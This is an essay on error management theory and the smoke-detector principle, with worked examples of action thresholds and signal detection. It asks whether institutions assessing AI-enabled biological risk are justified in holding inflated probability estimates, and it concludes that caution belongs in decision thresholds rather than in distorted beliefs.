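# Error management theory, the smoke-detector principle and biased beliefs about AI-enabled biological threats

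## The argument for erring toward alarm

Error management theory explains, in evolutionary terms, why people err more often in one direction than in the other. The psychologists Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle, who developed the theory, argue that because two opposite mistakes are seldom equally harmful, natural selection biased human judgment toward the less harmful one. Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine at Arizona State University, applies similar reasoning to cough, fever and panic in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). He argues that a well-regulated defence gives many false alarms when responding does little harm and missing a danger does serious harm.

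People who judge whether artificial intelligence could help someone cause a biological catastrophe can also make two kinds of mistake, one much more harmful than the other. The theory might give them a reason to assign disaster a higher probability than their evidence supports, or only a reason to take precautions against disasters they think improbable, which is much more familiar advice.

### Two errors and two kinds of bias

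A driver who wears her seat belt and gets home without a crash has made a false alarm, or false positive, because she treated a danger as present when it was absent. If she leaves the belt off and crashes, she has made a miss, or false negative, by treating a real danger as absent. Almost every trip with a belt on is a false alarm, but hardly anyone minds, because wearing the belt takes a moment's effort and causes some discomfort, while a miss can be fatal.

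Cost asymmetry is the difference in severity between a miss and a false alarm, usually given as a ratio. Suppose being in a crash without a seat belt is a thousand times as bad as the inconvenience of wearing one, and the belt prevents all of that harm. Wearing it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash exceeds one in a thousand. That break-even point is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which responding is better on average than not responding.

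The seat belt example comes from *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014), which uses it to separate what people do from what they believe. A driver buckles up even though she would say, correctly, that she is very unlikely to crash on this trip. An observer who saw only the belts might wrongly conclude that drivers greatly overestimate the danger of the road.

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) distinguishes behavioural biases from cognitive biases. A behavioural bias is a pattern of choice that produces one kind of error more often than the other. A cognitive bias is a belief that departs systematically from what the evidence warrants. The driver who wears a seat belt has an extreme behavioural bias but no cognitive bias.

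### Probability as degree of belief

Probability here means a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects something to be true. A person reaches the Bayesian belief by starting with a prior probability, held before the new evidence, and adjusting it for that evidence by Bayes' rule. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, imagine a world with nine sticks for every snake. A walker there glimpses a long thin shape in the grass. Before looking closely, he should put the odds of a snake at 1 to 9. Suppose snakes look like the shape he sees three times as often as sticks do. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 9, or a probability of one in four.

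So the walker should think it is probably a stick but jump anyway if the snakes are venomous. A second walker who jumps because he is sure he saw a snake does the same thing, but he has a cognitive bias.

A forecaster is well calibrated if about a tenth of the events she calls 10% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Weather forecasters can build up a record to test this in a season. There is no comparable run of cases for epidemics that someone causes with the help of AI, so nobody can show from a track record that an estimate of 1% a year is too high or too low. An inflated estimate could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

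### Who assesses the risk, and what they produce

AI developers do much of the work of assessing biological risk, partly because the law requires it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that European law obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate biological dangers, but leaves them considerable discretion over how, which makes the results difficult to compare. Government institutes also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Research organisations also recruit panels of biologists, security specialists and forecasters. Much of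 this work aims to measure uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause biological harm.

Forecasting panels produce probabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Developers classify their models' capabilities and decide on safeguards. Anthropic, for example, judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also from Anthropic, describes the launch of a model with almost all biology queries blocked. Only the probability is plainly a statement of belief. Blocking a query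 is an action, and a company that thinks harm is unlikely can still block queries without contradicting itself. A classification reads as a finding about what a model can do, but companies also use it to choose safeguards. An assessor who rounds a doubtful case upward might therefore be reporting a belief or taking a precaution, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

### The five steps

The defence of biased belief runs as follows.

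1. A missed threat costs far more than a false alarm.
2. Under such costs, natural selection favours systems that err toward alarm.
3. Biased belief about threats is therefore adaptive, and in that sense rational.
4. Institutions that assess AI-enabled biological risk face the same asymmetry.
5. These institutions may therefore hold inflated estimates of the risk.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument about AI and biology. This section reconstructs it from claims that different authors make for different purposes, and the early steps have much better defenders than the last one.

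Few would dispute that missing some threats does far more harm than wrongly suspecting them, and the claim about selection has support from several disciplines. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) list seventeen works, from Pascal's wager to models of animals that overestimate the risk from predators, and note that few of them cite each other. They rightly take this convergence as a sign that the logic is robust. But six of the seventeen rest on narrative reasoning alone, and agreement about how to weigh the harms of each error is little evidence of how any particular brain weighs them.

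The argument that alarm-prone systems produce rational beliefs depends on an unusual sense of "rational". In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) call the mind "adaptively rational" because it is well designed for problems that human ancestors faced repeatedly. They contrast this with standards such as accuracy, logic and financial return, but accept that people today may well want to meet those standards. A belief can therefore be rational in their sense even if it is false and poorly supported.

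The meaning of "belief" also matters. Haselton and Nettle say that by adopting a belief they mean "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, the driver wearing a seat belt arguably believes that she is about to crash, so the step from cautious action to biased belief holds almost by stipulation. Johnson and colleagues make the best case for the step. They grant that a creature able to estimate probabilities and consequences accurately could manage its errors through cautious action alone. But they argue that real brains can't do this because the information is poor and the calculation is demanding, and that selection may have favored skewed beliefs because they were easier to build or quicker to use. Their case for biased belief therefore depends on the believer's limits.

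It is easy to accept that institutions face errors with unequal consequences. Johnson and colleagues extend their logic to organisations and machines, including the choice of how large an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand. *Big bang, low bar* (2023), an essay on existential risk from AI, proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that greater potential damage should lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people does far more harm than leaving one biologist's question unanswered, though the harm from many thousands of unanswered questions adds up, and the true ratio is open to argument. But this bar is a threshold for action. Lowering it lets an institution attend to less probable dangers without changing how probable they are.

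The nearest published defence of erring toward alarm concerns states and their leaders. Dominic Johnson, the political scientist who led the survey of error management, argues in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020) that certain biases help in international politics. One is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's conduct by their character and motives when their circumstances may explain it better. In Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?*, Max Beilby recounts the main example. In the 1930s Neville Chamberlain attributed Hitler's demands to Germany's situation after the Treaty of Versailles, while Winston Churchill attributed them to Hitler's aims. Johnson argues that Britain would have resisted sooner if more Western leaders had shared Churchill's bias. Applied to biology, the argument would be that an institute that assumes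 the worst about a model and its users will have its defences ready in time.

The Chamberlain example is weaker than it looks. By Beilby's account, he went on trusting Hitler despite mounting evidence. If so, he needed only to believe the evidence, without any further bias. Blumstein (2021), one of Johnson's co-authors, notes in *Leveraging evolved instincts*, a warm review of the book, that Johnson also cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case where the same error did harm. Johnson also defends overconfidence, which includes underrating the bad consequences of one's own actions. A laboratory that took that lesson from the book would become less alarmed about its models. Johnson and colleagues do list "recommending biases" among the uses of error management, but they warn that biases which evolved under ancestral conditions can do damage where probabilities and consequences have changed.

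### The rival view

Critics of the argument can accept that the unequal costs justify a great deal of caution, but they deny that this caution requires a distorted belief. McKay and Efferson hold that, all else equal, no belief serves a decision better than the Bayesian one. Haselton and Nettle observe that it is better for a listener to expect an approaching noisy object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson agree, but reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival correctly and move out of the way in good time. The cost of being hit affects when the listener should move but does not change when the object will arrive.

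They allow one exception, in which biased belief serves as a shortcut for creatures that cannot calculate accurately. If some constraint prevents an accurate estimate (for instance, the brain tissue needed to calculate in every situation might require too many resources), a bias toward the safer error can work better than a bias toward the more dangerous one or random errors.

On the rival view, an institution has the staff and time to estimate the probability and the loss separately. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does roughly this. In its model, the annual probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% under stated assumptions about AI. It then converts the rise into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. A reader who doubts the probability can replace it and keep the estimate of the damage. Raising the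 probability because epidemics are terrible would have counted the deaths twice, and readers could not have removed the excess.

Boudry and colleagues object separately to the word "rational". A superstition does not become reasonable because the habit of mind behind it kept someone's ancestors alive, just as people earn no credit for the ingenuity of their immune systems. Evolution produced the habit, but the person who holds the belief still has to justify it. An institute that publishes a probability has the same obligation, and it cannot justify a high figure by pointing out that anxious ancestors left more offspring.

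An institution that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may still restrict a model severely, without inflating that estimate to 10%, if the loss would be large enough and the restriction's drawbacks small enough.

The rival view assumes that people can estimate the probability reasonably accurately, which is not obvious for AI and biology. There is little record to learn from, and the people making the estimates have the same evolved brains as everyone else. Johnson and colleagues find that individual minds are limited by poor information and the difficulty of calculation, and an office with a deadline plausibly faces similar limits. If those limits are severe enough to keep an institution from forming anything close to a Bayesian belief, McKay and Efferson's exception might cover it too. Otherwise, the conclusion about inflated estimates rests on an analogy with animals that could not write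 down their reasoning.

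## How the smoke-detector principle works

Doctors routinely use drugs to block pain, fever, cough and anxiety, usually without harming their patients. The body therefore seems to produce these defences much more often than it needs to, even though natural selection should have reduced so much useless suffering. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, recalls puzzling over this for several years before turning to signal detection theory, which engineers use to distinguish signals from background noise. He did not at first believe his calculations, which showed false alarms vastly outnumbering responses to real danger in a system that was working properly.

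Nesse dates the first clear statement of the principle to *Why We Get Sick*, his 1994 book with the biologist George Williams. Haselton and Nettle, who extended the principle to human judgment, cite his 2001 paper for the view that anxiety, stress and cough are evolved hazard detectors. In *What Questions Have Disappeared?*, Nesse (2001) wrote that selection has shaped mechanisms that produce a defence "whenever the costs are less than the protection they provide". He set out the mathematics at length in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), and his 2018 paper briefly restates the principle with medical examples.

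### Deriving the action threshold

An animal hears a noise that might come from a lion. It can flee or stay, and the lion is either there or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Nesse gives each a cost:

| | Lion present | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| **Flee** | Cost of fleeing (CR) | Cost of fleeing (CR) |
| **Stay** | Cost of an unprotected attack (CD) | Nothing |

Fleeing costs the same in both columns because the table assumes that it gives complete protection. Let p be the probability that the noise came from a lion. An animal that flees pays CR for certain. An animal that stays pays CD with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so on average it pays p × CD. Fleeing is the cheaper choice when CR is less than p × CD, and dividing both sides by CD gives the rule:

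flee when p > CR / CD

This ratio is the action threshold. (Anyone who looks up the 2005 paper should know that CD there means the cost of the defence and CH the cost of the harm, so the same threshold appears as CD/CH.)

In the 2018 example, fleeing uses 100 calories and an unprotected attack means a loss of 10,000, so the threshold is 1%. At that probability, the average loss from staying is 100 calories, the same as from fleeing. If the noise indicates a 3% chance of a lion, the average loss from staying is 300 calories and the animal should run. In 2005 Nesse used an impala and a steeper ratio, 300 kilocalories against 300,000, which lowers the threshold to one in a thousand. He adds that the impala doesn't calculate anything and only needs some mechanism that responds to how likely the danger is.

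The rule can also count against a precaution. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse estimates the chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day at below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the easier access, and that towns would be safer if they put parking meters beside the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department. He offers no figures for the losses from fires, so this is only a conjecture, but it illustrates how a small daily inconvenience can add up over decades.

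### How many alarms are false

Nesse concludes from the 1% threshold that "99% of responses will be false alarms". That is true of noises exactly at the threshold, where the chance of a lion is 1% and 99 of every 100 flights are unnecessary. But an animal that flees at 1% also flees from noises that indicate a 10% or a 90% chance, and fewer of those flights are unnecessary. So 99% is the largest share of false alarms this rule can produce, and the actual share depends on how common lions are and how well the animal can tell a lion from something harmless.

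Suppose that predators make 1% of the noises an animal hears. The loudness of each kind of noise follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for harmless noises and 2 for noises from predators, so some harmless noises are louder than some predator noises. The losses are still 100 and 10,000 calories.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is present than if it is absent. Before the animal hears how loud the noise is, the odds of a predator are 1 to 99, which is equivalent to the action threshold of 1%. The animal should therefore flee whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, meaning that the noise is more probable from a predator than from a harmless source. The ratio equals 1 where the two curves cross, midway between their averages, so the best cut-off is a loudness of 1.

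Out of 10,000 noises, predators make 100, and 84 of those are loud enough to cause flight. But 16% of the 9,900 harmless noises are also loud enough, and they cause about 1,570 flights. About 95% of flights are therefore false alarms. A noise right at the cut-off has a 1% chance of coming from a predator, but louder noises have a higher chance (36% at loudness 3), which brings the overall share of false alarms below 99%.

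Now give the animal better hearing, so that the averages are 4 apart. The best cut-off moves to the new midpoint, 2.

| Out of 10,000 noises | Averages 2 apart | Averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | 1 | 2 |
| Predators detected | 84 | 98 |
| Predators missed | 16 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1,571 | 225 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 95% | 70% |
| Average cost per noise | 32 calories | 5.5 calories |

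An animal that fled from every noise would lose an average of 100 calories per noise, and so would one that never fled. Even with the poorer hearing, it saves about two thirds of that. Better hearing reduces both false alarms and missed attacks, even though the calories lost by fleeing and by being attacked stay the same.

Nesse also argued in 2018 that more information can reduce false alarms without compromising safety. He was less optimistic in 2005. In the cases he worked through then, an attack was a thousand times as harmful as fleeing. False alarms made up 50% of responses when danger and harmless sources were equally common and 89% when danger caused a tenth of the cues, both far below 999 in 1,000. Moving the averages from 2 to 4 apart reduced the 89% to 65%. Nesse described this as only a small improvement because he thought the best cut-off would stay where it was. But the best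 cut-off moves from about −1.4 to about 0.8, which reduces the share of harmless cues the animal flees from 91% to about 21%.

Misses rise slightly in that case, from 0.04% of dangers to 0.07%. Because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, an animal with poor hearing has to run from nearly every noise, so it misses very few dangers. Better hearing lets it ignore most harmless noises in exchange for a few more misses, and its total losses still fall by more than 60%. Better evidence always reduces total losses under the best policy, and it usually reduces both kinds of error.

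The best cut-off also depends on how common danger is. Fleeing is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against danger multiplied by CR / (CD − CR). (In one example, Nesse divides by the sum of the two costs instead of the difference, which his own table requires. He gets 1/11 instead of 1/9, which hardly affects the result.) If predators made a tenth of the noises in the worked case instead of a hundredth, the cut-off would drop to about −0.2. The animal would then flee from 58% of harmless noises, but the share of its alarms that were false would fall to 84%.

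Patten (2018), in *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, used a simulation to explore what happens when an individual has to learn this frequency from experience. The simulated individuals faced severe events at various rates, and some adjusted their cut-offs to the events they had experienced. Those who adjusted mostly did well, but when four severe events fell in the first half of a run and none came afterwards, they kept raising false alarms after the danger had passed. Patten offers this as a model of depression after early adversity. That application is speculative, but anything that sets its cut-off from a short, unrepresentative history would have the same problem.

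### Partial protection and repeated decisions

Few defences work perfectly. If a response prevents only a fraction f of the loss, it saves an average of p × f × CD, and the rule becomes:

respond when p > CR / (f × CD)

The new threshold is the old one divided by the fraction of the loss that the response prevents. If fleeing prevents half the loss, the 1% threshold rises to 2%. If it prevents a tenth, the threshold rises to 10%. A response that prevents less than 1% of the loss is not worth 100 calories even when the lion is in plain view. In the worked example with poorer hearing, halving the protection raises the best cut-off from 1 to about 1.35. The animal then detects 74 predators instead of 84, and its false alarms fall from about 1,570 to about 870.

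Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, states a more general version that he calls his First Law. It compares the total expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, with and without the defence. A defence is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by enough to outweigh the defence's drawbacks. This version suits most human precautions. However terrible an attack would be, a restriction on an AI model needs a much higher probability of attack to justify it if determined attackers can mostly get around it than if it would stop them.

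The cost table also treats each decision as if it were the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, object that animals usually face the same choice repeatedly. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy at every step and gains two if it forages. It starves if its reserves reach zero, can breed once they reach ten, and dies if it forages while a predator is present. As they raised the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% per step, the best policy was to wait for stronger signs of danger before fleeing. The standard theory predicts instead that an animal should flee at weaker signs as predators become more common, a result Nesse had called consistent with intuition.

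When danger persists, hiding only postpones the meal to a time that is just as dangerous, when the animal will be hungrier. Hiding makes sense if the danger is likely to pass soon. I don't think this refutes the threshold rule, since the model applies the rule at every step.

Each flight leaves the animal with less in reserve, so the next one does it more harm. Any precaution that people have to keep up for years could become more burdensome in the same way.

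### Panic, cough and fever

Nesse regards a panic attack as the normal flight response occurring when there is nothing to flee from. Healthy people can be expected to have some of these attacks, but the threshold for alarm also shifts with experience. An animal that has been attacked by a predator should become easier to alarm, because the attack is evidence that predators are nearby. People who have a panic attack react as if they had met a real danger, so each false alarm makes the next more likely. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be a malfunction in which this process runs out of control, and that drugs which prevent attacks may help the threshold recover.

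Fever, unlike panic, comes in degrees. Nesse's Second Law is that the body should raise a graded defence until the total harm from the defence and the threat is as low as possible. The body can't hit this level exactly, so it should aim high if too little defence is much worse than too much. But a very high fever can cause seizures, so Nesse concludes that the body should aim slightly low near that level. The same reasoning that usually favours a stronger defence can therefore favour a weaker one when the defence itself can do serious damage.

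Blocking a defence such as coughing is usually safe but occasionally disastrous. Most coughs are unnecessary, so a drug that suppresses them usually brings relief at little risk. After surgery, however, coughing clears the lungs, and Nesse warns that suppressing it too much can lead to pneumonia. Doctors therefore can't infer that the next prescription is safe from many earlier ones that did no harm. Marks and Nesse (1994) had cautioned that a drug that permanently abolished all anxiety could also do harm. But Nesse also tells doctors not to withhold treatment because of a simplified theory, and says that they need studies of particular defences. When he wrote in 2005, researchers knew that blocking fever slightly prolongs chickenpox but did not know its effect on influenza.

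The principle has more mathematical than empirical support. Nesse found no measurements of how signals of danger and background noise are distributed for any bodily defence. He reasons that the two must usually be separable, because our defences are not constantly active, but that they may overlap a good deal for anxiety, because many people are anxious without apparent cause. The calculations show what a well-designed alarm would do, but they can't show that a particular person's panic or cough is well regulated.

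### The conditions for the principle

Nesse's principle applies only when responding does little harm, missing a danger does much more, and the animal can't be sure whether the danger is present. If fleeing used 5,000 calories instead of 100, the threshold in his example would be 50%, and the animal should stay put unless a lion was more likely than not. The threshold would also be 50% if fleeing still used 100 calories but an attack did harm equal to only 200. An animal that could always tell whether a lion was there would have no false alarms, whatever these numbers were.

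The derivation doesn't require the animal to hold a false belief. In the rule, p is the probability that a lion is present, given the noise, and the calories at stake affect only the threshold that the animal compares with p. An animal that flees at 1% can be right that the danger is unlikely, like the driver who wears a seat belt. If it overestimated every small probability tenfold and kept the same threshold, it would also flee from noises with a true chance of 0.1%, using 100 calories each time to save an average of 10.

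## How error management theory extends the principle to beliefs

Nesse's calculations are about responses such as fleeing, coughing and panicking. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied similar reasoning to judgments about what other people want and intend. Their first example was scientists, who generally think it worse to announce a false discovery than to overlook a real one, and so demand strong evidence before accepting a hypothesis. Engineers, by contrast, make fire alarms oversensitive because sleeping through a fire is much worse than getting up for nothing.

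Haselton and Buss argued that natural selection should have adjusted human judgment much as engineers adjust alarms. They expected biased judgment to be common because the two ways of being wrong are almost never equally harmful. Many psychologists at the time followed Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in explaining mistakes as side effects of mental shortcuts. Under error management theory, some of those mistakes could be signs of good design, because a person can be wrong more often and still lose less overall.

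They also wrote that reducing one kind of error necessarily increases the other, which is true only while the evidence stays the same. Sharper hearing gave the animal in the predator example fewer false alarms and fewer misses, and an institution that can run another test can also reduce both.

Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, list three conditions for predicting an evolved bias. People must have been uncertain, the problem must have affected survival and reproduction repeatedly over evolutionary history, and one error must have done more harm than the other. Their main application is courtship. They argue that missing a willing partner did ancestral men more reproductive harm than pursuing an unwilling one, and so predict that men overestimate women's sexual interest. Ancestral women who trusted a man who then left could have had to raise a child alone, so they predict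 that women underestimate men's commitment. They also predicted that men would not overestimate their own sisters' interest in sex, because the same asymmetry does not apply. The theory therefore predicts a separate direction of error for each kind of judgment rather than general pessimism or credulity.

### The snake example

Haselton and Nettle express the argument as a formula. A person either believes there is a snake or doesn't, and there either is one or isn't, which gives four possible outcomes. They assign each outcome a value for its effect on survival and reproduction. To simplify, they measure each error against the correct judgment in the same situation, so correct judgments count as zero and a missed benefit counts as a loss.

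Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Adopting the belief costs F if there is no snake, and not adopting it costs M if there is one, so the two choices cost the same on average when the odds of a snake, given the evidence, equal F / M. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The person should therefore adopt the belief when

likelihood ratio > prior odds against a snake × F / M

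In the example, snakes make up 10% of cases, so the prior odds against a snake are 9 to 1. A false alarm is a loss of 1 unit, the energy used to move away from a stick. A miss is a loss of up to 50 units. With a loss of 50, the threshold is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18.

A likelihood ratio below 1 means that the evidence makes a snake less likely. Suppose a walker passes 1,000 long thin shapes, 900 of them sticks and 100 of them snakes. Every stick lies still, and so do 18 of the snakes. A snake is therefore 0.18 times as likely as a stick to lie still, and this is the likelihood ratio. Of the 918 shapes that lie still, 18 are snakes, or about 2%. If the walker steps around all 918, he makes 900 false alarms, with a loss of 1 unit each. If he ignores them all, he makes 18 misses, with a loss of 50 units each. Both losses total 900 units, so a probability of about 2% is the break-even point, and he should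 step aside at any higher probability.

At this threshold, the odds against a snake are 50 to 1, because sticks were nine times as common as snakes to begin with and a stick is 5.6 times as likely as a snake to produce the evidence. Haselton and Nettle write that the absence of a snake is then over five times more likely than its presence, given the evidence. Their figure is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so it leaves out how much more common sticks were to begin with. Their rule is therefore much more cautious than their description suggests.

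| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability of a snake at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 2% |

(For a miss that costs 10, Haselton and Nettle print a threshold of 0.82, but their formula gives 0.90.)

The probabilities in the last column depend only on the two costs. If half of all the shapes were snakes, the likelihood ratio needed in the bottom row would fall to 0.02, but the probability at the threshold would still be 2%. This probability is the action threshold described earlier. Nesse's fleeing animal uses 100 calories even when the lion is real, so a miss loses it 9,900 calories more than fleeing does. Putting 100 and 9,900 into Haselton and Nettle's formula gives Nesse's answer of 1%.

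The word "bias" is ambiguous here. Haselton and Nettle call a threshold unbiased if it equals 1. By that standard the walker in the top row is biased against snakes, although he believes in a snake exactly when one is more likely than not. In 2003 Haselton and Buss had measured bias relative to the system that makes the fewest errors, which in this example has a threshold of 9. A walker who needs a ratio of 1.8 is biased against snakes on the first definition and toward them on the second. Neither definition depends on whether he estimates the probability correctly. The walker in the bottom row can know that the chance of a snake is 2% and so have no cognitive bias.

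### What it means to adopt a belief

So far the model is a rule about when to step aside. It becomes a theory of belief only because Haselton and Nettle define belief to include "behaving or reasoning as if" something were true, whether or not the belief is conscious.

If the walker merely behaves as if there were a snake, he can follow the formula without being mistaken about anything. If he believes a snake is more likely than not when the true chance is 2%, he has overestimated the chance by a factor of at least 25. The model is consistent with both readings, because the losses it includes, the energy spent moving away and the danger of letting a snake get too close, depend on where he steps.

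The readings imply different behaviour once he has a second decision to make. Suppose he is also deciding whether to give up the path for good. He would lose 40 units by giving it up if there is no snake, and 50 by staying if there is one. The threshold for giving up the path is then 40 / 90, or 44%. A walker who puts the chance at 2% will step around the shape and keep using the path. One who reasons as if the snake were certainly there will abandon it, which the original calculation doesn't support. Haselton and Nettle could reply that evolved biases stay within their own domains, since they think the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms. But a published probability doesn't stay in one domain, because other people use it for decisions its authors never considered.

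Some of Haselton and Nettle's own evidence fits the behavioural reading better. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched someone fill two containers from the same box of sugar, then preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". It is hard to believe that they thought the second container held poison. Haselton and Nettle also report that people keep their distance from AIDS patients while understanding that mere contact doesn't transmit the disease. On the researchers' definition, these people have adopted a belief in contagion even though they know better.

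Other evidence does concern what people think. In several experiments, participants saw pictures paired with electric shocks and overestimated how often the shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. This overestimate is a cognitive bias, so the theory does have examples of the stronger kind, but researchers have to establish each one separately. McKay and Efferson add that the claim about belief is new only if some constraint keeps people from forming Bayesian beliefs.

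### Fear of outside threats and optimism about oneself

The same formula can also favour doubt. In a second example, 40% of men will desert a woman who has a child with them. Rejecting a man who would have stayed does her 5 units of harm, and trusting one who leaves does 30. She should then believe in a man's commitment only if the evidence is at least four times as probable from a committed man as from a deserter. This means the probability that he is committed must reach 86%, compared with 2% for the snake. In both cases the rule protects against the worse mistake, which is doubting too much for the walker and believing too much for the woman.

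Haselton and Nettle use this flexibility to explain why people seem both too fearful and too hopeful. Trying and failing often does little harm, while never trying means missing the whole benefit. They therefore expect people to overrate what their own efforts can achieve, just as people overrate external dangers. They call someone with both biases a paranoid optimist. They cite a finding that people think themselves less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. They also cite an analysis of more than 70 surveys from nine countries, in which people tended to think their own lives were improving while life in their country was getting worse.

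People tend to underestimate their chances of falling ill, which looks like the opposite of what the smoke-detector principle predicts. Haselton and Nettle attribute this to people's optimism about how well their own precautions work. That may be right, but it shows how flexible the theory is, because the same underestimate counts against it if illness is classed as an outside threat and supports it if illness is classed as something people try to prevent. A prediction is firm only if the researcher says beforehand which description applies.

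Error management theory predicts that people in a simulated outbreak will be too afraid that others are infectious and too confident that they can avoid infection themselves. By analogy, a company that assesses its own AI model would be too suspicious of its users and too trusting of its safeguards. The first error would raise its estimate of the remaining risk and the second would lower it. Even someone who fully accepts the theory therefore has no reason to expect the overall estimate to be too high, or to think that it should be.

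Haselton and Nettle also expect biases to change with circumstances. Missing a threat is more dangerous for someone who is ill, alone or in the dark, so cues of vulnerability should make people quicker to see danger. Fox (2024) goes further in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*. He accepts that people may inherit biases in perception and in emotions such as disgust, but argues that they learn biased beliefs about things they can't directly perceive, such as another person's honesty, from their own experience of the consequences of mistakes. He points out that neither women past menopause nor women who especially want a committed relationship show the predicted doubt about men's commitment. He considers it fair to call the claim that these beliefs are inherited a just-so story, meaning a plausible-sounding evolutionary explanation with no direct evidence.

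Fox's evidence is less decisive than he thinks. An inherited bias that switches off when pregnancy is no longer possible would produce the same result in older women. He also counts a bias as probably learned if the person could plausibly have noticed that one error was worse than the other, and almost any bias about something important would meet that test. Still, his version would suit professional assessors better than the original does, since nobody inherited a view about AI models. Under his version, an assessor who had spent years preparing for pandemics might accept weaker evidence of a threat than a colleague who had not. Fox thinks people set these standards unconsciously, so the assessor might not notice. Natural selection has not tested a standard that comes from one person's career, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to trust it.

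### Organisations, machines and states

Johnson and colleagues apply error management to organisations and machines as well as to minds, and mention commercial competition, the stock market, politics and medicine. They write that these systems differ only in what undergoes selection and how.

Engineers can test a smoke alarm in smoke, count its mistakes and change the setting. Natural selection adjusted the fear of snakes over a great many encounters, some of them fatal. An institute that assesses the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic has been through neither process. There has been no long run of such epidemics to eliminate institutes that judge the risk badly. If the institute leans toward alarm, its staff chose that bias and need to justify how strong it is.

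Johnson and colleagues illustrate the value of error with a simple case. When acting is worthwhile, someone who overestimates the chance of success still makes the right decision, while someone who underestimates it may wrongly hold back. When acting is not worthwhile, overestimating leads to the wrong decision and underestimating to the right one. So an error helps only while the payoffs favor the decision it leads to, whereas an accurate estimate leads to the right decision in both cases.

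Johnson and colleagues nevertheless speak of recommending biases, and one entry in their survey looks like a recommendation for governments. They credit the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the conclusion that it is better for a state to err by overestimating others' aggressive intentions and arming itself in response than by assuming others are harmless and risking attack.

Tetlock (1998), in *Social Psychology and World Politics*, is much more guarded. He begins with the harm done by the fundamental attribution error, which Johnson later defended in *Strategic Instincts*. A peaceful state arms because it can't be sure of its neighbours. The neighbours attribute this to hostile character and arm in turn, and the first state takes their weapons as proof that it was right to worry. Tetlock writes that the result is at best a lot of unnecessary defence spending and at worst needless bloodshed.

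Tetlock then gives the other side. Deterrence theorists, who hold that credible threats of retaliation prevent attacks, "might note" that being quick to infer hostile intent can be adaptive, because it leads to fewer missed threats like Hitler's Germany, though also to more false alarms. Tetlock calls this "a classic signal detection problem", in which a balanced view depends on how probable each error is and how much one wants to avoid it. He doesn't say which error is better. He later observes that the same biases can reduce or worsen conflicts, depending on the circumstances, and that researchers know remarkably little about which styles of reasoning make political judgments more accurate. Johnson and colleagues report one of the positions he sets out as his conclusion.

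His account of arms races also shows a limit of the analogy with snakes. Arming against a peaceful neighbour can make the neighbour dangerous, whereas jumping away from a stick doesn't turn it into a snake. The false alarm then makes the threat more likely, which a fixed cost of 1 can't represent. Johnson and colleagues use courtship to illustrate a version of this problem, warning that when two parties each adjust to the other's bias, both biases can grow.

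More recent evidence suggests that security officials already lean toward false positives without being advised to. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. It reports that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, and that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The study measured accuracy, so it can't settle whether the officials' errors ever led to better policy. But if the bias shrinks after two minutes of training, institutions probably don't have to accept it.

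Johnson and colleagues warn that evolved biases can do damage in modern conditions. They add that people tend to give very small probabilities too much weight. Someone thinking about a 1% chance of catastrophe may therefore already be overreacting before they deliberately adjust upward.

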